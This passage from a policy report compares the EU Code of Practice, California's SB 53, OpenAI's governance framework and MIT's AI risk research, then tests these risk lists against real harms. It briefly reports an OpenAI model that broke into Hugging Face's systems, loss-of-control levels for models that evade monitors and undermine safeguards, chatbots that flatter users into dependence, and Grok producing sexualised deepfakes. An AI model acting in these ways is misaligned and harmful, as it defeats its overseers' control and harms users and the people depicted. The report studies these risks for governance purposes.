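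The experts gave two reasons for the change. They wanted the compulsory list to contain only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also accepted that some of the removed risks were serious, but thought other laws dealt with them better. They named the EU's data protection law, its laws on online platforms and dominant technology companies, and the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use.

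### Whether other laws fill the gap

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) challenges both reasons. The definition names fundamental rights, and under the Act, risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT argued that a model that thousands of products depend on can spread an old kind of harm further than before, even if weaker models have the same fault.

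CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against people who used it. If this pattern holds more widely, some discrimination grows with capability and would meet even the experts' narrow reading. But the research covers only one dialect and one kind of prejudice, so it can't show whether bias in general grows with capability.

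CDT's case against relying on other laws is stronger. Suppose a small firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of a frontier model. The AI Act classes such tools as high-risk, so the firm has to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through its product's design or by giving users technical information. The firm can't retrain the underlying model, even if the bias comes from there. Under the third draft, the model's developer could decide not to assess discrimination, and did not have to tell the firm how it had checked its data for bias.

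The other laws the experts named have gaps too. The platform law requires only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. The law on dominant companies applies only to firms the Commission has designated, and it does not require them to assess such risks. Data protection law applies to many models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

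CDT (2025) also published a joint letter in which civil society groups cited a report that EU legislators had expressed "great concern" about the Code. Other critics wanted a less demanding Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that some provisions went beyond the Act and would use up limited resources for managing risk.

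The difficulty of measurement probably influenced the result too. The Code requires developers to set measurable levels of capability for each compulsory risk. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group that worked on risk assessment for the Code, later argued with colleagues that such levels are poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights. But the final Code lets developers use other criteria for risks outside the compulsory list when levels of capability don't fit. The experts could have allowed the same flexibility for discrimination and kept it compulsory.

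### The four compulsory risks and the rest

The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, four risks are compulsory for every company that signs:

- **CBRN:** the model could enable attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
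- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of these risks, a developer has to write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It also has to define at least one capability level that the model has not yet reached. If it can't show that the overall risk is acceptable, it must not release the model until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk.

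Developers must also list risks beyond the four that could be systemic, drawing on a longer set of examples than the one in the third draft. The experts added public mental health and the concentration of power, which are missing from almost all the company frameworks. The examples still include discrimination, privacy and sexual images made without consent.

After compiling the list, the developer decides which risks on it are systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The developer then has to analyse each systemic risk and decide whether it is acceptable, much as it would for the four compulsory risks.

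The Code leaves much to the company's judgement, as in the case of emotional dependence on chatbots. A developer has to consider this risk because public mental health is one of the Code's examples. The developer could then argue that people also became attached to much weaker chatbots, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. A critic could reply that a model with a better memory and a more convincing personality creates a much stronger attachment. The Code doesn't resolve this disagreement, and the company makes the first decision.

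This still improves on a short list alone, because the developer has to look for risks that the list leaves out. The Code also directs developers to use information from incidents and near misses, and suggests interviews with members of the public. But outsiders may not see the result, since the full report on each model goes to the Commission's AI Office and companies can publish a summary.

The experts assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to keep the focus on risks specific to frontier models. This focus would keep the system manageable but also give developers more support for excluding older kinds of harm.

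### California's single-incident condition

California legislators wrote a much narrower definition. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

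The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Lowering it to 50 widened the definition somewhat but did not affect harms that happen one person at a time. The bill also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful federal government activity, which would include most military uses.

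Three invented cases show how the two sets of rules differ. In the first, an AI agent acting alone shuts down a hospital network overnight and 60 patients die. In the second, an agent acting alone tricks two million people into paying it an average of $600 each over a year, a total of $1.2 billion. In the third, a chatbot gives wrong advice about medicine doses in separate conversations over a year, and 4,000 people are seriously injured.

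| Case | Total harm | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shuts down hospitals | 60 deaths | Catastrophic | Compulsory, as loss of control |
| Agent defrauds people | $1.2 billion | Depends on what counts as one incident | Probably compulsory, as harmful manipulation |
| Chatbot gives wrong doses | 4,000 serious injuries | Not catastrophic | Developer must consider it but may exclude it |

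The fraud is the closest case under SB 53. The law lists theft by deception, and the total loss is above $1 billion. The losses would be catastrophic if a court treated the two million thefts as a single campaign, but not if it treated each theft as a separate incident, because the largest would be worth only a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. If human criminals closely supervised the agent, the case would fail however much money they stole, because this provision requires the agent to have acted without oversight.

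The chatbot injures 80 times as many people as the threshold requires, but no single conversation injures more than one. It would still be excluded without the single-incident condition, because bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

In the EU, the same chatbot raises an obvious risk to public health, so the developer has to consider it. SB 53 doesn't require this. But weaker models also give wrong medical advice, so a developer in the EU could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

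California's narrow definition can reasonably be defended because legislators can address other AI risks in separate laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. In October 2025, California adopted a separate law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 53 is therefore better understood as one part of the state's rules than as its whole list of AI risks. The danger is that people elsewhere may copy the definition without the other laws.

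Both lists also leave out some risks that could be just as severe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examined six catastrophic risks. Chin included CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because companies already test for the relevant capabilities. The other three were gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, which Chin considers increasingly credible as catastrophes. Neither law requires companies to consider the environmental or geopolitical risks, and a gradual loss of control would be hard to fit under California's single-incident condition.

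### What OpenAI changed for regulators

A legal list can add to the risks a company chooses to cover. OpenAI's voluntary framework of 2025 leaves out persuasion, but the company also needed a document that would meet its legal duties in California and the EU. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU's four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation. The table shows how far OpenAI has developed its assessment of each one.

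| Risk | Levels of capability | Estimates likelihood and severity? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Yes |
| CBRN | Three, mainly for biological and chemical threats | Yes |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Not yet |

OpenAI defines manipulation and then gives it one short paragraph, while the other risks have a table of levels. It describes its approach as exploratory and says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. It also believes monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

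That preference is reasonable up to a point, because an influence operation's success depends on who posts the material, how many fake accounts spread it and whether anyone pays attention. Hugging Face argued similarly in 2024 that manipulation depends too much on context for developers to evaluate it in the model alone. Google DeepMind has nevertheless set a level for harmful manipulation, so setting one is possible despite this difficulty.

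On the published evidence, OpenAI's treatment of manipulation appears to fall short of the Code. The Code lets developers replace measurable levels with other criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four, which include manipulation. It also requires them to estimate likelihood and severity for every systemic risk they identify, and OpenAI says it currently makes these estimates for the other three compulsory risks. The AI Office receives an unredacted version of the framework, which may contain more detail.

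OpenAI also defines manipulation more narrowly than the EU does, concentrating on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The EU's definition also mentions long conversations in which people don't realise a model is influencing them, and the exploitation of people because of characteristics such as race or disability. A chatbot that gradually persuaded many lonely users to act against their own interests would fit the EU's definition more easily than OpenAI's.

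For persuasion, the legal list has mostly changed documentation so far. OpenAI has put persuasion back into an official document but has not published a test or threshold that could delay a release. Monitoring after release is not a new safeguard either, because OpenAI was already investigating covert influence operations when it removed persuasion from its voluntary framework.

Loss of control better illustrates how a legal list can affect the substance of a company's framework. OpenAI's voluntary framework treats deception and attempts to undermine safeguards as research subjects and sets no thresholds for them. OpenAI's document for regulators defines three levels that include them. A model reaches the second level if it can, among other things, reliably avoid detection in many kinds of test, even when people monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI might have written these levels without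 the law, and it doesn't say which safeguards each would require, but staff can now compare models against them.

The CBRN entry falls between the two. The law names nuclear and radiological risks, and OpenAI promises more research on them, but it still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical risks, for the same reasons as before. As with manipulation, the legal list determines which headings appear in the document but not how much work the company does under each.

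OpenAI also combined the two laws in a way that could narrow the range of risks it looks for. It uses "systemic risk" for both the European and the Californian concepts, and illustrates severe harm with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. California also counts serious injuries, so an attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 500 would exceed the state's threshold but not OpenAI's figure for deaths. OpenAI gives these numbers only as examples, but staff who used them as a guide would overlook the slow harms that the EU definition allows for.

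The framework lists no systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones. OpenAI may have considered public mental health or discrimination in its reports to the AI Office and decided they did not qualify. If so, it has not explained that decision in the public document, and people outside the company can't challenge its reasoning.

A legal list makes a category harder to remove. OpenAI must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and it can't drop harmful manipulation as a category without departing from the Code.

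### Enforcement by late 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It appears not to have announced any such fine by early December 2026. The Code is still voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

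The AI Office is also still working out how the Code should operate in practice. In July 2026 it discussed with the Code's signatories how information on real-world use could help them assess systemic risks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The office said this information could complement pre-release tests. That gives some support to OpenAI's interest in monitoring, but not to replacing tests with monitoring.

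Changes elsewhere in the AI Act have weakened the argument for moving discrimination off the compulsory list. The experts had relied partly on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* now describes that date as the "original" one. During any delay, a model developer can leave discrimination to the firm that builds the hiring tool, even though the Act does not yet require that firm to address it.

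California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and no penalty under it appears to be public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies comply. The advocacy group expected officials to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions.

The thresholds also limit what officials learn from near misses. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems, two companies' security teams had to respond, but nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to the state only if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

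California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. These definitions determine which companies the law applies to. Nobody has a duty to review the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the harms it counts.

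## Counting and ranking the risks that frameworks leave out, 2024 to 2026

The EU and California lists treat discrimination, manipulation and slow harms differently, but finding out what most lists leave out requires collecting many lists and sorting their contents into the same categories. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland began publishing such a collection in 2024. They and their colleagues have since used its categories to count which risks government documents mention and to ask experts which are most severe.

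### Building the MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks copied from existing frameworks, meaning any documents that sort AI risks into categories. It started with 777 risks from 43 frameworks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). It had 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by the time Slattery, Saeri and colleagues described it in the journal *Patterns* (*The AI risk repository*, 2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit and Chin's study of catastrophic risks among the latest additions.

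The team searched a large academic database and seven collections of preprints in April 2024, followed up citations and consulted experts. This produced 17,288 records. Two researchers read titles and abstracts using software that learns which records are relevant and moves similar ones up the queue. They stopped after screening 7,945.

Before relying on the software, the researchers checked whether it would find four key papers they already knew. It ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue. They blamed a bug and switched to a different model, which ranked that paper among its first two results. The check worked because they knew which papers to look for, so they could not run a similar check for a framework none of them had heard of.

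Experts suggested nine of the first 43 frameworks, and all 31 added later came from recommendations, so recommendations account for more than half of the collection. The team accepted only documents in English and excluded any that dealt with a single sector, place or kind of risk. Those limits are sensible for a collection of general frameworks, but they would exclude a long paper on companion chatbots alone.

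The researchers copied each risk in its original wording and classified it in two ways. One, the causal taxonomy, records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Fraud by a criminal who clones a bank customer's voice would count as human, intentional and after deployment. Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it. The break-in at Hugging Face, by a model that OpenAI had not released, would count as before deployment.

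The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team started with DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy and changed it until it fit the collected risks. The most common risks that DeepMind's version had no category for were AI safety failures, security weaknesses in AI systems, and races between developers or governance failures. One person classified each risk, with discussion where needed, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way.

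### How much of the list a framework covers

The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains. When the repository first came out, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks. That figure is now out of date. In the April 2025 revision of their paper, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) report that the best framework covers 19 of the 24 subdomains, which is 79%, although they print it as 70%. In the 2026 version, the best framework covers 20, or 83%.

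The most complete list now covers more subdomains than earlier ones did, while the average framework still covers about a third. A low score doesn't make a framework bad, since one about language models doesn't need to cover every risk. It becomes a problem when an institution adopts such a framework as its only checklist.

Combining several frameworks still leaves gaps. If a ministry merged three average frameworks, each missing a random two-thirds of the 24 subdomains, about 30% of the subdomains, or roughly seven, would be missing from all three. In practice, frameworks tend to leave out the same subdomains. Only two of the 74 frameworks cover AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed. A ministry that picked three at random would have a 92% chance of getting none that cover it.

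Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of frameworks, which makes them the rarest subdomain after AI welfare. They arise when AI systems interact. The systems might collude, for example, or a failure in one might spread to others. The incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 soon made these risks a practical problem.

Other subdomains were uncommon in the 65 frameworks that Slattery and colleagues counted in 2025. Unequal performance across social groups appeared in 17% of them and competition between developers in 21%, while unfair discrimination appeared in 63% and weapons and cyberattacks in 57%.

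These percentages can also make coverage look better than it is, because a subdomain may contain several different harms. Humiliating or sexual images of real people come under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", so a framework that discusses only voice-cloning scams would count as covering that subdomain. "Overreliance and unsafe use" combines emotional dependence on a chatbot with misplaced trust in its medical advice, which DeepMind's taxonomy also grouped together in 2021.

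### What government documents mention

The MIT group next asked which of the 24 risks appear in laws and policies. Its material came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Reading the whole archive by hand would have taken too long, so the group used a language model. In a pilot, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains, it compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The group chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then gave every document one of three scores for each risk:

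- 1 if the document does not mention the risk
- 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, without specific measures
- 3 if it describes measures in detail, usually in at least a paragraph

The April 2026 update covers more than 1,000 documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five least covered risks are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm. AI system security, governance failures, unreliable performance, privacy and transparency get the most coverage.

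Six documents is a small test for a method applied to more than 1,000, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation is still under way. The Initiative also found that the model tends to record coverage where there is none when a document uses governance language. That error probably inflates the count for governance failure. Because it raises counts, it is less likely to explain why so few documents mention power centralisation.

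The archive consists mostly of US federal documents, many of them proposals that never became law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses only 684 federal documents, dated January 2020 to January 2026. The security of AI systems is mentioned in 332 of them, environmental harm in 38, power centralisation in 21, the devaluation of human effort in 16, multi-agent risks in nine and AI welfare in none.

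For each of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the documents that mention it describe measures in detail, and only one does so for power centralisation.

### How 272 experts rated the same risks

Counting how often officials mention a risk does not measure how important it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate measure of importance from a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number who could rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

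For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Suppose an expert gives the levels 10, 15, 25, 30 and 20 points. The expected severity is 0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5, or 3.35, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

The scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The change left a gap between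 "severe" and "catastrophic", so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, their estimates stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

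Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability of catastrophe, and they warn against inferring one because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so two of the highest-ranked risks partly describe the same event.

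An average can also hide sharp disagreement. If a quarter of a panel puts the chance at 57% and everyone else says 5%, the average is 18%, which nobody on the panel believes. Experts in the study disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as power centralisation.

People who join such a panel may also be more worried than those who don't. Of the 826 invitations the researchers could trace, 163 led to a completed survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Experts rated risks in their own fields, so the people rating each risk had chosen to study it. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. About 79% of the panel were from Europe or North America, and only two of those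 who gave a region were from Africa.

The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad comparison between risks, and even that comparison depends on the question asked. Overreliance ranked only 20th by severity, but it came eighth when the researchers asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most. One possible reason is that the severity scale has no column for mental health or personal relationships. An expert worried about lonely people becoming dependent on chatbots could record deaths or injuries but had no place to record loneliness.

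### Power centralisation in both results

The table lists the five risks the experts rated most severe, with the counts for each from US federal documents and from the 65 frameworks in the 2025 version of the repository.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Frameworks that cover it | Federal documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
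| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 25% | 123 | 40 |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 21% | 251 | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 57% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 41% | 21 | 1 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 37% | 91 | 25 |

The entry for weapons and cyberattacks has two possible values because Hung and colleagues appear to have swapped its label with the one for fraud.

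The experts rated power centralisation almost exactly as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. It appears in 41% of the research frameworks but only 3% of the federal documents.

Environmental harm and inequality, two other slow, structural risks, follow the same pattern. Both were among the five that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe after pragmatic safeguards, but each appears in fewer than 6% of the documents. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write less about risks that are hard to agree on, that build up gradually or that nobody clearly has a duty to address. Privacy and security fit existing kinds of regulation, so officials can adapt those rules.

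The comparison does not prove that the United States neglects power centralisation, because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws, even those that affect AI. One of these is competition law, the obvious tool against a company that gains too much power. An antitrust case against an AI developer could limit its power more than 20 policy papers that mention the subject. Environmental and employment law could also fill other gaps. The counts therefore can't show whether another part of government is handling a risk, which is one of the tests for a blind spot.

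The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, yet only 20% of the federal documents on fraud mention the sector. To measure such gaps, Hung and colleagues converted the vulnerability rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the sector's share of documents. A sector with the top rating and a 20% share would get 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. With that rating, finance could score zero on fraud only if every document on fraud mentioned it. Banks also have to follow many general rules that the archive excludes, so Hung and colleagues use the scores to rank sectors for further study, not to estimate how much regulation is missing.

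Frequent mentions of a risk don't show that a government is managing it. Competition between developers or states appears in 251 documents, but only 41 describe in detail measures to address it. The coding rules count a document only if it treats this competition as a danger, but a language model could still misclassify some documents that only call for the United States to win.

The results at least give institutions reason to explain why they leave a risk out. An official who says competition law deals with the concentration of power in AI can cite the relevant cases and legal powers. If there are none, the low count for that risk begins to look like neglect.

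A risk's ranking also depends on which harms the severity scale includes. Power centralisation could score highly in the Delphi study because damage to democratic norms was one of the ten kinds of harm on its scale. OpenAI's criteria and California's law would give such damage no weight by itself.

### AI welfare and the missing column

The Delphi study included AI welfare, and 48 of the experts said they had relevant knowledge. But the severity scale covered harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, with no column for harm to an AI system. Experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate".

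Many experts found this risk difficult to rate. An expert might rate it as negligible because AI systems can't be harmed, because they can be harmed only slightly, or because the scale had nowhere to record the harm, and the rating doesn't show which reason applied. The questions about vulnerability and responsibility had a similar fault. They listed seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors, all of them human, and the experts disagreed about whether they were judging harm to AI systems or to people.

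Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures for this reason, put the data in a supplement, and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. This was better than publishing a misleading rank, but someone who looks only at the charts will see 23 risks, while the headline results refer to 24.

The missing column also affected later work. Because no federal document mentions AI welfare, Hung and colleagues' formula subtracts nothing from its vulnerability ratings and counts each rating in full as a gap. This raises every sector's overall score, an increase based on ratings that the Delphi team had judged unreliable. Hung and colleagues noticed this and repeated their analysis without AI welfare.

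A better form would have experts first estimate how likely AI systems in 2030 are to be capable of being harmed, and then separately rate how severe the harm would be if they are. An expert who answered 2% and "severe" would no longer look the same as one who answered 80% and "minor". Sceptics and believers could then record what they disagree about, though this would not settle whether AI systems can suffer.

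Adding a column for AI systems to the scale is hard because somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe for them. A developer can run millions of copies of one model, and it is unclear whether to count them as one possible victim or as millions. Animals raise a simpler version of the problem. The scale has no column for them either, and Saeri and colleagues say their study probably undercounts risks to animals as well.

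### One AI item among 33

The Delphi study ranks AI risks only against each other. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks AI against other global risks, such as wars, floods and recessions. More than 1,300 experts and leaders rated a fixed list of 33 risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a single item, so the report cannot rank specific AI risks against each other. Some other items, such as misinformation and cyber insecurity, also involve AI, but respondents could not show how much of their concern was about AI.

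Respondents ranked the AI item 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. A government that read only one of these rankings would put AI near the bottom or the top of its list, depending on which one it read.

The single item also combines different fears. One respondent may be thinking of mass unemployment, another of an engineered pandemic and a third of a company with more power than most states, yet all three score the same phrase. Support theory suggests that splitting the item could change both the total concern and the ranking. The Forum's survey is therefore useful for dividing money between AI and flood defences, but gives little help in deciding how to spend the AI share.

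### Risks outside the 24 categories

The three MIT projects are less independent than they look because they share the same 24 subdomains. The team derived these from published frameworks, then used them to classify government documents and to write the Delphi questions. If every framework had missed a harm, it would have had no subdomain, so the language model would not have scored it and the experts would not have been asked about it.

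Agreement between the projects is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete. Most of the 74 frameworks also date from after 2020, and many concentrate on language models, so they probably reflect what interested researchers during the same few years. Translating frameworks written in other languages would be one practical way to look for a 25th category.

The repository is at least easy to correct. Anyone can propose a framework through a public form, and the team reviews proposals twice a year. The team also added multi-agent risks to the categories it had taken from DeepMind, even though few frameworks covered those risks. But a proposal has to be a framework that covers several kinds of risk, so a new harm reported by a nurse could not be proposed until someone had included it in a framework.

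## Testing the lists against harms that occurred

The MIT projects compare lists with each other and with expert opinion. Another check is to see which lists included the harms that became prominent between 2023 and 2026. Emotional dependence on chatbots, sexualised deepfakes, weaker hiring of young people, and AI-enabled hacking are useful test cases because their treatment varied so much from list to list.

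The table gives the starting point for the four blind-spot tests: who had named each harm and which framing choice left it out.

| Harm | Early list that named it | List that left it out | Choice responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | DeepMind's taxonomy, 2021 (in part) | OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Criteria for severity and suddenness |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Google researchers' taxonomy, 2022 | xAI's framework, December 2025 | Narrow meaning of "malicious use" |
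| Fewer jobs for young people | DeepMind's taxonomy, 2021 (job losses in general) | Bletchley agenda, 2023 | Focus on misuse and loss of control |
| AI-enabled hacking | Oxford workshop report, 2018 | Few (OpenAI tracked it from 2023) | None |

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families followed, and in August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that nine states were suing OpenAI by October 2026. The states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They also argue that some of its models flatter users and imitate emotion in ways that build dependence. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group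 that has filed about 16 private cases with other lawyers, announced one in October 2026 over the death of a 15-year-old.

These allegations don't prove that a chatbot caused a death. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement while the facts emerge in court.

OpenAI's own figures show how common the warning signs are. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the rates had not changed by February 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 1.35 million people a week were showing signs of heightened attachment. The groups overlap, and the figures can't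 show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many of these people would have been in distress anyway.

DeepMind's 2021 warning about over-reliance mostly concerned misplaced trust, but clearer warnings followed. A 2024 taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues named psychological addiction and isolation, as Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. OpenAI itself discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o. The risk had therefore been publicly described well before OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025.

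It is less clear whether someone else at OpenAI was handling it. OpenAI's standard safety tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, and the company had done some research on emotional reliance. But it added emotional reliance to those tests only in October 2025, two months after the first lawsuit over a death.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* scores the August version of GPT-5 at 0.507 on emotional reliance and the October version at 0.976, where 1 is the best possible. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had described GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement in this area. The scores suggest that a test before release would have shown how much was left to fix, which took about two months. Like OpenAI's later tests, though, these scores measure the model's answers, not its users' health.

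Emotional dependence was a partial blind spot for OpenAI until October 2025, partial because of the earlier research. Leaving it out of the Preparedness Framework has been easier to defend since then because other staff now test for it. OpenAI has also built a safeguard that recognises risk accumulating over a conversation, but applies it to self-harm and harm to others, so the company still looks for a crisis more than for a slow withdrawal from other people.

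Character.AI fell outside the lists. It was not among the twelve developers that had published a frontier framework, and the Bletchley organisers had limited their subject to the most capable models. A lonely teenager can become attached to a chatbot that isn't at the frontier, so the choice of which systems to include excluded this harm.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, 2026, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says that the service will continue but that it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 (Character.AI, 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). The bankruptcy shows that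 a risk missing from most frontier frameworks can help bring down a company, though it doesn't establish that the families are right.

### Sexualised deepfakes from a mainstream chatbot

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photographs of real people. They typed requests such as "put her in a bikini", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), and Grok posted the results publicly.

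Estimates of the scale differ because researchers used different criteria. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million images, or 41% of Grok's posts, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, or 65%, including images of men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images it analysed.

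The campaign group also estimated that about 23,000 images showed children. It had classified a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The estimate implies that the sample contained only about 100 images of children, so this figure is less certain than the total, though the harm is serious even at the lowest estimates.

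xAI (2025) updated its frontier framework on 30 December, just as the flood began. The framework covered malicious use and loss of control, the same two categories as the version xAI had published in August. Someone who asks a chatbot to undress a colleague is using it maliciously in the ordinary sense. But xAI concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, large-scale violence and cyberattacks, so a broad heading contained a narrow list.

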